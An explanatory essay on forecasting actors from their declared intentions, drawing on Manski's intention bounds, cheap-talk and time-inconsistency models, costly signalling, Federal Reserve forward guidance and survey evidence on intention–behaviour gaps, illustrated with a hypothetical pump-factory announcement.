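# Predicting actors from their declared intentions when intentions change

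## What a declared intention is and how it can come apart from behaviour

A declared intention is an actor's public statement of what it plans to do, sincere or not. Examples include pledges in a party's election manifesto, companies' announcements about investment and central banks' remarks about where interest rates will go. Forecasters often start from such statements because an actor usually knows more about its own plans than outsiders do. But plans change, so even an actor who was sincere in January may do something else in December.

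Follow-through is the share of declared intentions that actors carry out as stated and on time. A revision is a change in the plan itself between the statement and the time for action. The horizon is the time between a statement and the behaviour it is about.

### What "I will" can mean

People use much the same words for five different things.

An intention is more than a wish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) describes the philosopher Michael Bratman's account, in which intentions control conduct, resist reconsideration and shape further planning. For example, someone who intends to cook tonight buys fish at lunchtime and turns down an invitation to the pub. Her plan is partial (she hasn't thought about the sauce) and she can still drop it, but she doesn't reconsider it every hour.

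A person can predict their own behaviour without having decided what to do. Owens (2006), in *A simple theory of promising*, imagines someone whose friend wants him at an anti-war demonstration on Saturday. He leans towards going but wants to see Saturday's newspapers first. He says that he has not decided but will probably be there, and that it would be reasonable to keep him a seat on the coach. He is predicting his own behaviour much as he might predict a neighbour's.

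A conditional plan makes an act depend on a circumstance, as in "I'll read a book tonight if there's nothing on the radio." If something good is on, the speaker can leave the book unread without departing from the plan.

A commitment adds an obligation to act. On Owens's account, a man who promises a friend a lift home gives her the right to require it of him. Warning her that he has changed his mind does not release him. Someone who only announces an intention owes his listeners less. He must be sincere, must not mislead them about how likely he is to act, and must take reasonable steps to warn them if he changes his mind.

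An aspiration, such as "I want to get fit", states a desired result without specifying an action. Conner and Norman (2022), in *Understanding the intention-behavior gap*, distinguish goals of this sort from behavioural intentions, such as exercising at least five times a week. Only the behavioural intention specifies an action that an observer can check at the end of the week.

The gap between what people intend to do and what they expect to do can be measured. Warshaw and Davis (1984), in *Disentangling behavioral intention (BI) and behavioral expectation (BE)*, argued that expectations predict behaviour better. Armitage, Norman and Alganem (2015), in *Expectations Are More Predictive of Behavior than Behavioral Intentions*, tested this by asking 152 students on a Thursday whether they intended to drink alcohol that Sunday and, separately, how likely they were to do so. The amount they then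 drank had a correlation of 0.41 with the likelihood answer and 0.22 with the intention answer (1 would be a perfect match). Their second study, of 141 people at weight-loss clinics in Kuwait, gave weaker support. Neither initial intentions nor initial expectations predicted weight after six months, though changes in expectations over the first four weeks did. The paper also cites 77 polls in which voters' intentions and expectations differed, and the expectations were right in 60. That comparison partly reflects what voters know about other people, since a voter guessing the winner can draw on what the neighbours say.

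Public statements often don't make clear which of these the speaker means. In January 2012 the committee that sets interest rates at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, said it expected to keep them exceptionally low until late 2014. *Macroeconomic Effects of Federal Reserve Forward Guidance* (Campbell, Evans and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes two readings of such a statement. On the "Delphic" reading, the committee was forecasting a weak economy and its own usual response to it. On the "Odyssean" reading, it was promising to hold rates down even if recovery came early. An Odyssean promise is time-inconsistent, because once it has had its effect, the bank would rather not keep it. If the economy had revived in 2013 and the committee had raised rates, it would have broken its word on the Odyssean reading but only made a poor forecast on the Delphic one. Evans had already proposed a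 clearer, conditional plan, in which the committee would pledge to start raising rates if unemployment fell below 7 percent or expected inflation rose above 3 percent.

### One announcement, five histories

Suppose a firm that makes pumps announces in January 2027 that it will open a factory in a certain town by the end of 2029, with 400 jobs. The end of 2029 comes and the site is an empty field. Any of these could have happened:

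1. The firm lied. It never meant to build, and wanted a rival to give up its own plans for the region.
2. It lacked the means. The managers still want the factory, but the builders' bids came in at twice the budget and the bank refused to lend the difference.
3. Circumstances changed, and its rule called for something else. The firm has always built when orders outran capacity for a full year. In 2028 orders fell.
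4. Its goals changed. Orders held up and the money was there, but the same directors decided they would rather run a small firm that designs pumps for others to make.
5. Different people took charge. A competitor bought the firm in 2028, and the new owners had never wanted the factory.

All five cases look the same to an outside observer. Even someone who has read the board's minutes can mistake a change of circumstances for a change of goals. The way to tell them apart is to ask whether the firm would have built if orders had stayed high. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) uses the broader categories of honest error, deception and bad luck. These suit a study of why big projects cost more than planners forecast, but they don't cover a board that changes its mind.

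The finer division matters because each history calls for a different precaution. A forecaster guarding against lies should ask what the firm gains if people believe it and what it has put at risk. Flyvbjerg and colleagues mention computer-game companies that try to pre-empt sales of competitors' games by repeatedly announcing release dates they then miss. Such announcements are cheap talk, meaning statements that the speaker loses nothing by making or breaking. They recommend giving the speaker a financial stake, and cite a British proposal that local authorities asking for transport money put up at least 10 percent of the cost themselves.

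How much lying to expect depends on the setting. In a study of 234 rail and road projects, deliberate slanting was a stated main cause of inaccurate traffic forecasts for 25 percent of the rail projects and none of the road projects. Rail schemes, unlike most road schemes, typically compete with one another for discretionary grants. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) attributes bias in small projects mainly to honest optimism, and bias in big strategic ones mainly to deliberate misrepresentation. These claims are about incentives to mislead, and a 400-job pump factory would fall somewhere in the middle.

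When the firm lacked the means to carry out its plan, it fooled itself as well as everyone else. Students who gave "realistic" dates for finishing a thesis took 55 days on average, 22 more than they had predicted. Flyvbjerg and colleagues recommend taking the outside view, which means ignoring the details of this factory and looking at how similar projects fared. The British transport department does this with a table of past overruns. It adds 15 percent to a road budget if the funder will accept a 50 percent chance of overspending, and 32 percent if the funder will accept only a 20 percent chance. The method also works against slanted budgets, because it does not rely on what the promoter says.

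If orders fall, the forecaster instead needs the firm's reaction function, the rule by which an actor turns circumstances into decisions. Anyone who knew that the firm builds after a year of excess orders could have ignored the press release and watched the order book. Such rules can be quite exact. Campbell and colleagues fitted a simple rule for the Federal Reserve's interest rate to the years 1996 to 2007 and compared it with the rate that markets expected a year ahead. The typical gap was 9 basis points (0.09 percentage points), so traders expected the Federal Reserve to keep behaving as it usually did.

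A change of goals has no outward indicator, such as an order book, for a forecaster to watch, so about the best a forecaster can do is ask again nearer the date. *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016) describes private changes of this kind, the "second thoughts" people have at the moment of acting, when a tempting alternative turns up or they were in two minds all along. It also lists more ordinary reasons why sincere intentions fail, such as forgetting or missing a brief opportunity.

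When the people in charge may change, a prediction depends on who might replace them and what the successors could undo. Construction already done binds a successor in a way that a speech does not. Joe Cahill, the state premier who started the Sydney Opera House, told his people to make so much progress on the site that no successor could stop the building, according to a later premier.

If the forecaster used a perfect lie detector on the pump firm's directors in January 2027, it would detect a lie only in the first of the five histories, because the directors were sincere in the other four. The political scientist Sebastian Rosato made the same point about states in 2015, in International Security's *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*. He argues that governments can hide or misstate their present intentions, but that their future intentions are harder to know. Even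 a state that knew a rival's current plans with confidence could not know its later ones, because new policymakers arrive, existing ones change their minds, and technology or the balance of power shifts. He concludes that fierce competition between the two countries is virtually inevitable if China completes its rise. That conclusion is too strong to rest on the premise that intentions can change. How often they change is an empirical question, and even a rough answer would be useful.

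### What to judge a prediction against

The obvious standard is the outcome: whether the factory opened by the end of 2029. A factory that opens in March 2030 with 250 jobs is a miss as stated, and the scorer should decide how to count such a case before checking the outcome.

Follow-through alone can make a statement seem more useful for prediction than it is. A firm that says it will keep its head office where it is will nearly always turn out to be right, but the statement adds almost nothing to a forecast, because most firms stay put anyway. This is why follow-through is compared with a base rate, which is how often actors of this kind behave in this way, whatever they have said. Suppose that 10 in 100 comparable pump makers open a factory in any three years, and that 70 in 100 of those that announce one do so. A common way to score probabilities is to square the gap between the forecast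 and the result (1 if it happened, 0 if not) and take the average, so that lower is better. Three forecasters would score as follows on the firms that made announcements.

| Forecast for each announced factory | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Base rate only: 10 percent | 0.57 |
| The firm's word at face value: 100 percent | 0.30 |
| The firm's word, discounted for past follow-through: 70 percent | 0.21 |

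Three in ten announcements here do not lead to building, but announcements are still very informative. To find this out, someone has to count the firms that built without announcing as well as those that announced and did not build. Sheeran and Webb describe the same exercise for individuals, using a two-by-two table of whether people intended to act and whether they did. Most of the mismatch came from people who intended to act and didn't.

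The most demanding comparison is with a rival forecast, ideally a market price. Interest-rate futures are contracts whose value depends on where a rate stands at a later date, so their prices, adjusted for risk, give a running prediction of that rate (Campbell and colleagues adjust by 1 basis point per month). Traders have also read the central bank's statement and seen the dot plot, the chart of Federal Reserve officials' own rate projections, so a forecaster who relies on either is competing with a price that already reflects it. The price movement in the minutes or hours around an announcement shows how much the announcement changed traders' expectations, but only the outcome can show whether they were right to change them. There are no futures on pump factories, so the rival forecast for one might be only a local lender's guess.

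### Why the horizon matters

Manski (1989), in *The Use of Intentions Data to Predict Behavior*, showed that stated plans and behaviour can diverge even when people are honest and know the true odds, because what they later do can depend on events they could not have known about when asked. The longer the wait, the more such events can occur. If a plan has a 20 percent chance of being revised each year, independent of earlier years, it has an 80 percent chance of lasting one year, 51 percent for three and 33 percent for five.

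Real revisions cluster around elections, takeovers and recessions. Flyvbjerg and colleagues contrast a standard electoral term of 4 years with the 10 to 15 years that commonly pass between the first planning of a large infrastructure project and its opening. A politician who announces such a project therefore has little reason to expect to be in office when it is finished.

Some intentions are also more stable than others over the same period. Conner and Norman report that, across seven pooled studies of physical activity, intentions correlated with behaviour at 0.60 when they had stayed stable and at 0.27 when they had not. They also cite work on healthy eating in which intentions that held steady for six months were better predictors over six years. Asking about an intention twice is therefore worthwhile, but getting the same answer both times doesn't guarantee that the intention was stable.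 *Beyond the cross‐section*, an article from December 2025, points out that intentions vary over short spans that widely spaced surveys miss. Consistency is also weaker evidence from a company than from a survey respondent, because a company can repeat last year's statement out of habit.

### Why famous failures give no failure rate

The Sydney Opera House had an initial budget of 7 million Australian dollars, but it cost 102 million and was finished ten years late. It is a good case for studying how a plan goes wrong, but because people remember it for going wrong, it can't show how often plans do.

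*How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes, 1990) gives an example of this problem. Scholars trying to explain rapid economic growth had studied fast growers such as Taiwan, South Korea and Brazil, saw that all of them tightly controlled organised labour, and concluded that this helped. Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 on labour repression and compared the scores with growth between 1960 and 1982. Within East Asia, repression accounted for 56 percent of the variation in growth. Across the full sample it accounted for only 7 percent, and more repression went with slightly slower growth. Slow growers had repressed labour just as often as fast growers. The pattern that had persuaded scholars came from their choice of countries, though Geddes's scale is crude and she does not claim that so simple a test refutes the theory.

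Someone who collects ten abandoned factories may likewise find a boastful chief executive behind every one, but boastful chief executives may well have announced most of the factories that opened, too. Ten failures also don't establish a failure rate, because they could be ten out of twelve announcements or ten out of a thousand. Geddes's remedy is to define the whole set of cases first, then study all of it or a random sample. Deciding what belongs in the set takes judgement, since it could be pump factories, all factories, or everything a company has ever said it would do. *Insights and Pitfalls*, a later article on the same bias, treats this choice of comparison as crucial to whether a study is biased at all. Even a broad set can leave out relevant cases. One study of major projects in 20 countries found that nine in ten ran over budget, but measuring an overrun requires a final cost,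 which projects abandoned at the design stage never have.

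## What theory says a stated plan can reveal

Before treating low follow-through as a sign of lying or poor judgement, a forecaster needs to know what rate honest, well-informed actors would produce.

### Honest answers to a yes-or-no question

Manski worked out what a stated plan can reveal when people answer a yes-or-no question about something they might do. The stated plan, i, is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no. The behaviour, y, is 1 if the person acts and 0 otherwise. The person knows s when answering, while z is what has yet to happen but will affect the choice, so y depends on both s and z. For a firm thinking of building a pump factory, s includes today's order book, and z includes next year's orders and the builders' bids.

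Manski assumes that people have rational expectations, meaning that they know what they would do in each possible future and how likely each future is. They therefore know P(y=1|s), the probability that they will act given what they know now. If a mistaken yes is as bad as a mistaken no, they say yes when this probability is above 1/2 and no when it is below.

Everyone who says yes then has at least an even chance of acting, so the average for that group must be at least 1/2. By the same reasoning, the average for those who say no is at most 1/2:

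P(y=1|i=0) ≤ 1/2 ≤ P(y=1|i=1)

The probability for the whole population is the average of the two groups, weighted by their size:

P(y=1) = P(i=1) × P(y=1|i=1) + P(i=0) × P(y=1|i=0)

This is lowest when half of those who said yes act and nobody else does. It is highest when all of those who said yes act, along with half of those who said no. Since P(i=0) equals 1 − P(i=1), the limits are:

P(i=1)/2 ≤ P(y=1) ≤ P(i=1)/2 + 1/2

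If 60 of 100 firms say they will build, the expected number of factories is between 30 and 80. The range is 50 percentage points wide whatever share of firms says yes. Knowing each firm's size or industry does not change the limit of 1/2 for the firms that say yes or for those that say no.

In Manski's example, everyone has a 51 percent chance of acting. Everyone says yes, which is the best answer available to them, and about half of them act. The gap between 100 percent and 51 percent therefore doesn't show that half the respondents misjudged themselves. A similar gap can arise when everyone says no. Das, Dominitz and van Soest (1998), in *Comparing Predictions and Outcomes*, imagine households that each have a 40 percent chance of buying a car in the next year. They all say no, and 40 percent of them buy one.

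People can therefore be completely honest, know their odds perfectly, and still follow through only 55 percent of the time. A rate well below 50 percent means that at least one of the best-case assumptions is false. Surveys have found rates both above and below 50 percent.

Outside surveys, the two mistakes are rarely equally serious. A firm whose bank punishes missed plans might announce a factory only when it is 80 percent sure of building it, while a firm that gains a lot from the publicity might announce one when it is 20 percent sure. If every firm uses some threshold t in place of 1/2, those that say yes act with probability at least t, and the limits on the population's probability of acting become t × P(i=1) and P(i=1) + t × P(i=0). At a threshold of 20 percent, four in five announced factories could go unbuilt even if every firm judged its chances correctly. A forecaster who compares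 how often two companies follow through is therefore partly comparing how sure each wants to be before announcing a plan.

Das and colleagues show that answers become harder to interpret when there are more than two options. Suppose a firm thinks there is a 40 percent chance that its spending will fall, a 25 percent chance that it will stay the same and a 35 percent chance that it will rise. The firm could honestly give any of the three answers. If it reports the most likely outcome, it says "fall". If it reports its median forecast, it says "stay the same". If it reports its average forecast, and the possible rises are much bigger than the possible falls, it says "rise". With three options, even the most likely one may have a probability only just above a third.

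### Why probabilities reveal more

Most of this vagueness comes from reducing a probability to a yes or a no. Suppose each of 100 firms has a 51 percent chance of building, and each of another 100 has a 95 percent chance. All 200 say yes, which hides the difference between the groups. If they gave probabilities instead, the averages would be 51 percent for the first group and 95 percent for the second. Those are also the shares expected to build, so Manski's wide range would narrow to a single number for each group.

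Adding "uncertain" as a third answer helps only if the forecaster knows what people mean by it. One person may use it for anything between 40 and 60 percent, another for anything between 10 and 90. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, suggests letting people give a range of probabilities, since some who say "50 percent" may only mean that they have no idea. They could then answer "0 to 100 percent", leaving "50 percent" for people who think the odds are even.

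The meaning of a stated plan also depends on whether the actor is predicting its later choice or reporting what it would choose today. In Manski's 1989 example, a voter is asked about her choice a week before an election, and one candidate is due to have a medical examination before the vote. There is a 60 percent chance that the candidate is healthy. The voter would prefer a healthy candidate to the opponent by 1 point of benefit, but would prefer the opponent to a sick candidate by 3 points. If she is asked to choose today, she picks the opponent, because 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 is negative. If she is asked how she expects to vote next week, she names the candidate being examined, because the examination will probably go well. A company that publishes its strategy may likewise be describing the choice it would make with today's information, which can differ from the choice it expects to make.

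### Why a common shock defeats averaging

With enough respondents, individual surprises should cancel out. If 1,000 firms each have a 51 percent chance of building, independently of the others, the number that build will usually be within about 30 of 510.

The cancelling stops when one event decides the outcome for every firm. Suppose every firm will build if parliament approves a subsidy, none will otherwise, and approval has a 51 percent chance. Each firm can truthfully report a 51 percent chance of building, but either all 1,000 factories will be built or none will. Asking another 1,000 firms in the same position would add no information. Such an event is called a common shock. To test his limits against observed behaviour, Manski has to assume that there are no common shocks, or at least that people's outcomes are not too closely linked.

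When the same shock hits everyone, it is also hard to tell afterwards whether people had judged the odds badly. Das and colleagues found that Dutch households had, on average, underestimated their future incomes in at least four of five years. The data could not show whether the households were poor forecasters or the economy had surprised them several years running. Even a large survey taken before a recession or an election provides only one observation of the event that matters most.

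### When talk is cheap

Manski's respondents gain nothing by distorting their answers, but a firm may want something from its audience. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models cheap talk between a well-informed sender and a receiver, who hears the message and then takes an action that affects both.

Suppose the pump firm knows how many jobs its factory will bring, while the town knows only that every number from 0 to 400 is equally likely. The town wants to build one home for each job. The firm wants 40 more homes than jobs, because spare housing makes recruiting easier. Each is worse off the further the number of homes is from the number it wants.

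If the town believed exact figures, a firm planning 200 jobs would announce 240. Once the town learned to subtract 40, the firm would add 80, and the figures would soon be uninformative. A vaguer message can still be informative. If the firm says "small", the town assumes fewer than 120 jobs and builds 60 homes, the middle of that range. If the firm says "large", the town builds 260. A firm planning 100 jobs would like 140 homes, which is closer to 60 than to 260, so it truthfully says "small". The dividing line falls at 120 jobs because a firm planning exactly that many would like 160 homes, which is equally far from 60 and 260.

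Crawford and Sobel proved that informative messages in their setting always work like this, with the sender in effect revealing only which interval the truth lies in. The closer the two sides' interests are, the more the sender can reveal. The firm's messages could distinguish seven sizes of factory if it wanted only 4 extra homes, but none if it wanted 100 extra. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, found mistakes in the original proof and supplied a correct proof of the theorem.

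Stated plans can be informative when nobody would gain from lying. Lecture slides from Columbia University describe a group hunt that succeeds only if everyone joins in. Each hunter privately knows whether the effort is worth it, and all of them say beforehand whether they will go. A hunter who doesn't want to go gains nothing by saying yes, and one who does want to go would ruin the hunt by saying no, so everyone tells the truth. But another outcome is also possible, in which people ignore what the others say and so have no reason to choose their words carefully.

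*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) argues that talk does not generally solve problems of this sort, but that it should sometimes be believed. Cheap talk can also change what a rival thinks a state intends, even when the usual explanations of why the rival would believe it do not apply. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager, 2024) discusses a case in which Germany told Russia its position privately and in noncommittal language, when German leaders had staked no reputation at home and made no explicit sacrifice.

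A forecaster should treat a precise figure as a range when it comes from a speaker who has a stake in the outcome. The town may learn no more from "400 jobs" than from "large". The width of the range depends on how far the speaker's interests differ from the listener's, which the listener has to learn from a source other than the message.

### Plans that stop being worth carrying out

A speaker can mean well towards listeners and still announce a plan they should not believe. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a government that does not want houses built on a flood plain and announces that it will not pay for flood defences there. If people believe the announcement, they live elsewhere and the policy costs nothing.

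An example with invented numbers shows why they might not believe it. The government cares about the total of everyone's gains and losses. Living on the plain is worth 10 to the families, flood defences would cost taxpayers 30, and floods would do 50 of damage to unprotected houses.

| What families do in period one | What the government does in period two | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Live elsewhere | Nothing | 0 |
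| Build on the plain | Refuses to pay for defences | 10 − 50 = −40 |
| Build on the plain | Pays for defences | 10 − 30 = −20 |

In period one, the government does best to announce "no defences", because this could keep the total at 0. Once the houses are there, the total is −40 without defences and −20 with them, so the government pays for the defences. The families can work this out in advance, so they build.

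The general argument takes only a little calculus. Let p be the policy in period two, x what the public does in period one, and S(x, p) the welfare that the government wants to maximise. The public acts on the policy it expects, so x depends on p. A government that could fix its policy in advance would count both the direct effect of p and its effect through x:

∂S/∂p + (∂S/∂x × dx/dp) = 0

By period two the public has already acted and x can no longer change, so the government only considers the direct effect:

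∂S/∂p = 0

The two conditions generally give different policies, unless expectations about p have no effect on x or x has no effect on welfare. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004) points out that this difference, called time inconsistency, can arise even when the government and citizens share the same aims and no unforeseen shock occurs.

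Kydland and Prescott also applied the argument to inflation. In their model, unemployment falls below its normal level only when inflation is higher than people expected. A government that has promised stable prices is therefore tempted to allow some inflation once people have acted on the promise. People anticipate this and expect inflation from the start, so the country gets inflation without lower unemployment. The Academy traces the central bank reforms of the 1990s to this research, which turned attention from individual decisions to institutions that could make promises credible.

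Something similar can happen to the pump firm. Suppose it announces a factory because a rival is about to enter the region and it will need the capacity to compete. The rival hears the announcement and stays away, so the firm can supply the region from its existing plants and the factory is no longer worth building. If the directors had foreseen this in January 2027, the announcement would have been a bluff. If they hadn't, they were sincere, and a forecaster could have known their plan better than they did by asking what they would want to do once the rival had stayed away.

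### What a costly signal proves

An actor can make its stated intentions more believable by doing something that a bluffer would be unwilling to do. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways for state leaders to do this. They can sink costs by doing something that is expensive straight away, such as mobilising troops. Or they can tie their hands by creating a penalty that applies only if they fail to follow through, for example by making a public threat that voters would punish them for abandoning.

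Suppose that keeping the rival away is worth 8 million to a pump firm that means to build and 3 million to one that doesn't. Spending 5 million on drawings and site work would leave the first firm 3 million ahead and the second 2 million behind, so only a firm that means to build would do it. A contract to pay the town 5 million if the factory fails to open would also deter a bluffer, but it would cost the serious firm nothing as long as it built. For this reason, leaders in Fearon's model do better on average by tying their hands, as the contract does, than by spending up front, even though being able to tie their hands makes war more likely. Leaders in the model never bluff with either signal. Fearon notes that real leaders sometimes do, and he leaves the reason as a puzzle.

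Money spent on drawings shows what the firm wanted when it spent it, but that money is gone whatever the directors decide in 2028. The contract's 5 million penalty can still affect that decision. If the directors come to prefer a smaller firm and dropping the factory would be worth 4 million to them, they will keep building to avoid the penalty. If it would be worth 9 million, they will pay the penalty and drop the factory.

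Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, adds two more types by asking when the actor pays and whether the cost depends on what it does afterwards. For the pump firm, they would look like this:

| | Cost does not depend on building | Cost depends on building |
|---|---|---|
| Paid now | Sunk cost: drawings and site work | Reducible cost: a deposit that the firm recovers if it opens the factory |
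| Paid later | Instalment cost: years of rent on the site | Tied hands: a penalty if the factory doesn't open |

Instalments bring back the problem that signals are supposed to solve, because the firm may stop paying them. Quek also notes that when the United States announces that it will build a base abroad, it has not yet sunk any cost. The same is true of a company that announces an investment of 100 million. Until it signs or spends something, it can announce a large number as easily as a small one.

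In Quek's experiments, all four types of signal made a threat or promise more credible when they were expensive, but only signals with reducible costs did so when the amounts were small. These results are evidence of what observers believe, but they don't show that those beliefs are correct.

Scholars dispute how often actors tie their hands. The economist Thomas Schelling developed the idea in the 1950s, and he and others used it to explain American alliances and the small garrison in West Berlin, whose soldiers' deaths would have drawn the United States into a war. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues that this picture of the Cold War is false and that states prefer flexible commitments because a binding one could drag them into the wrong war. If he is right, actors most avoid the signals that would best protect a forecaster against a change of mind, because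 they want to stay free to change their minds. A forecaster should therefore read a commitment's exit clauses before giving it much weight.

### Delphic forecasts and Odyssean promises

The Delphic and Odyssean readings of forward guidance, a central bank's statements about its own future interest-rate decisions, concern different parts of the rate. Slides by Campbell and colleagues split the Federal Reserve's interest rate into two parts:

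interest rate = g(economic conditions) + deviation from the rule

Here g is the bank's reaction function. Delphic guidance, named after the oracle at Delphi, covers only the first part, while Odyssean guidance promises a deviation. Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew he would want to leave the ship when he heard the Sirens.

A central bank might make an Odyssean promise when its interest rate is already at zero and it can't cut any further. If people believe the rate will stay at zero even after the economy recovers, they expect a boom and spend more now. When the recovery comes, the extra spending has already happened, and keeping the promise risks inflation. The bank would then prefer to raise the rate, so it is strongly tempted to break its promise. Nothing binds it the way ropes bound Odysseus to the mast, so Campbell and colleagues conclude that it must rely on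 its reputation for accuracy and honesty.

Suppose a bank says its rate will be zero until the end of next year, and a forecaster expects an early recovery in which g would give 1.5 percent. If the statement is Delphic, she should predict 1.5 percent and disregard the date. If it is Odyssean and she thinks there is an 80 percent chance the bank will keep its word, her expected rate is 0.3 percent. If she can't tell which reading applies, she should put some weight on each.

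If a central bank unexpectedly signals higher rates only because it has decided to be stricter, forecasters should raise their unemployment forecasts. If it does so because it has good news about the economy, they should lower them. From 1994 to 2007 they lowered them, so professional forecasters seem to have treated the Federal Reserve's statements partly as news about the economy. *Forward Guidance and Macroeconomic Outcomes since the Financial Crisis* (Campbell et al., 2017) attributes these puzzling reactions entirely to Delphic guidance, which conveys the bank's view of the economy. It does not rule out some successful Odyssean guidance, which commits the bank to a future policy. In the paper's model, Odyssean guidance appeared to help the economy from late 2011, though simply following a rule would have worked better in the years just after the financial crisis.

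The Federal Reserve also signalled most of its departures from its usual rule before making them. Between 1996 and 2007, it revealed 40 percent of them one quarter ahead and another 40 percent at least two quarters ahead, according to Campbell and colleagues. So even when an actor follows a very regular rule, its statements can help a forecaster predict departures from that rule at short horizons.

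### What happens when goals change

A firm may announce a factory and never build it because it lied, lacked the means, faced new circumstances, changed its goals or came under different control. Each theory explains some of these causes better than others.

| Theory | Departures it covers | If goals change |
|---|---|---|
| Manski's best case | All except lying | Covered only if the actor knows the odds of changing |
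| Cheap talk | Lying | A truthful message reveals only the present plan |
| Time inconsistency | Changed circumstances, when people's response to the plan alters what is worth doing | The goal is fixed by assumption |
| Sunk costs | Lying | The money is gone and no longer affects the choice |
| Tied hands | Lying, and some changes of goals or control | The penalty works if it exceeds the gain from quitting |
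| Delphic guidance | Changed circumstances | The old rule gives the wrong forecast |
| Odyssean guidance | The temptation to return to the usual rule | The promise holds only if the new goals leave a reason to keep it |

Manski's framework looks the most complete. He places no restriction on how people decide, so the unknown future z can include second thoughts or a takeover as well as a fall in orders. But the person answering has to know how likely these things are. Suppose the pump firm's directors see a 90 percent chance of building, assuming they will go on wanting the factory. If there is a 50 percent chance that they will stop wanting it, the true chance of building is 45 percent. They sincerely say yes, but firms like theirs follow through less than half the time, a rate that Manski's limits rule out.

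Manski later came to doubt that people know such odds. In 2004 he wrote that rational expectations assumptions are often "implausible in the extreme", because people deciding whether to stay in school face the same gaps in the evidence as the economists who study them. A board estimating the chance that its goals will be different in three years is probably worse off, because it may never have changed them before or may not remember doing so.

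Kydland and Prescott note that a new administration with different priorities immediately changes what people expect. This helps a forecaster once the administration is in place, but one working two years earlier still has to guess who will win and what they will want. The economist Robert Pollak had already studied successive generations with different preferences, each choosing the best policy given what later generations will do. The method works backwards from the last generation, so it needs the successors' preferences as an input. Applying it to the pump firm would require knowing what a buyer would want before there is a buyer.

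## Surveys and experiments that compared people's plans with what they did

In the autumn of 1973, researchers asked a large sample of Americans who had finished high school in 1972 what they expected to be doing in October 1974. A year later they asked them what they had done. Manski tested his limits against these answers and a similar follow-up of women's plans to have children. The answers fit the limits if at least half of the people who said they would do something did it, and at most half of those who said they wouldn't did it anyway.

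### Work, study and children

| Plan | Acted after saying yes | Acted after saying no | Within the limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, 1973–74: have a job | 80% | 42% | Yes |
| Men, 1973–74: take academic courses | 67% | 6% | Yes |
| Men, 1973–74: serve in the armed forces | 67% | 1% | Yes |
| Men, 1973–74: take vocational courses | 16% | 3% | No |
| Men, 1973–74: be a homemaker | 9% | Under 1% | No |
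| Women, 1970–75: have more children | 66% | 12% | Yes |
| Women, from 1970: have the next child within two years | 41% | 29% | No |

The results for women in the class of 1972 also fell outside the limits for vocational courses, and narrowly outside those for military service. Manski thought chance was an unlikely explanation in samples this large, and he saw no obvious common shock. The first survey's question covered all of October and the second's only the first week, so someone whose course started on the 14th would have seemed to have abandoned the plan. This difference could hardly explain a rate as low as 16 percent.

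The men who expected to take vocational courses were badly overconfident, but they were still five times as likely to take one as the men who didn't expect to. The men's answers would have improved a forecast based only on the overall rate of 5 percent. A forecaster who knew how often earlier classes had followed through could have treated a "yes" as about a one-in-six chance of taking a course.

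The answers about jobs were accurate in total, even though many individual answers were wrong. About 74 percent of the men expected to work and about 70 percent did, but some 1,430 who had expected to work did not, and some 1,070 who hadn't expected to work did. These two kinds of mistake largely cancelled out in the total, which can't happen when forecasting a single person or firm.

In the fertility survey, 40.5 percent of women intended to have more children and 34 percent had one within five years. Westoff and Ryder, who made the comparison, suggested that the women had not foreseen how unfavourable the times would be. Manski replies that a gap this size doesn't need that explanation.

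The women were much worse at predicting when they would have another child than whether they would. Among those who intended to have one, 41 percent of those who expected it within two years had a child in that time, as did 29 percent of those who expected to wait longer. Conception is only partly a matter of choice, so some women who missed their date were unable to keep to it and had not changed their minds. Still, forecasters should trust a stated date less than the intention itself.

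### How much an intention adds to past behaviour

Psychologists have since run hundreds of follow-ups, many of them on health. *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change* (Conner and Norman, 2025) combines reviews covering 465 tests and reports an average correlation of 0.42 between intentions and later behaviour. *Inconsistency between words and deeds* (Yang, Li and Liu, 2025) reports almost the same correlation, 0.41, in 92 studies of exercise.

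People who ran last month are more likely both to intend to run next month and to do it. In the 239 tests that controlled for past behaviour, the correlation between intentions and behaviour fell to 0.22. Self-reports may also exaggerate how well intentions predict behaviour. In their 2022 review, Conner and Norman cite research in which intentions and people's sense of control together explained 26 percent of the variation in self-reported exercise, but only 12 percent of the variation in objectively measured exercise.

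The same review shows how much depends on the strength of a yes. Almost 1,000 adults rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that they intended to do the recommended amount of exercise each week for a month. This is how many then reported doing so in all four weeks:

| Strength of intention | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 (neutral) | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met the target | 0% | 0% | 9% | 17% | 28% | 33% | 51% |

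People who said they wouldn't exercise were nearly always right, partly because doing nothing is easy. Even the firmest intentions were little better than a coin toss at predicting whether people would meet this strict target. Moving from 6 to 7 on the intention scale made more difference than moving from 4 to 6, so a forecaster who treats "we plan to" and "we will definitely" as the same may lose useful information.

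### What happens when an experiment changes the intention

*Does changing behavioural intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) pooled 47 experiments to estimate how much behaviour changes when intentions do, which correlations can't show. Researchers randomly assigned some people to a treatment that strengthened their intentions, then compared their behaviour with that of a control group. The treatments raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores are spread) and changed behaviour by 0.36, roughly half as much.

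Treatments that changed intentions more also tended to change behaviour more. But 15 other experiments changed intentions by only 0.07 and still changed behaviour by 0.20, so some treatments must have worked in other ways, perhaps by making people more confident that they could act.

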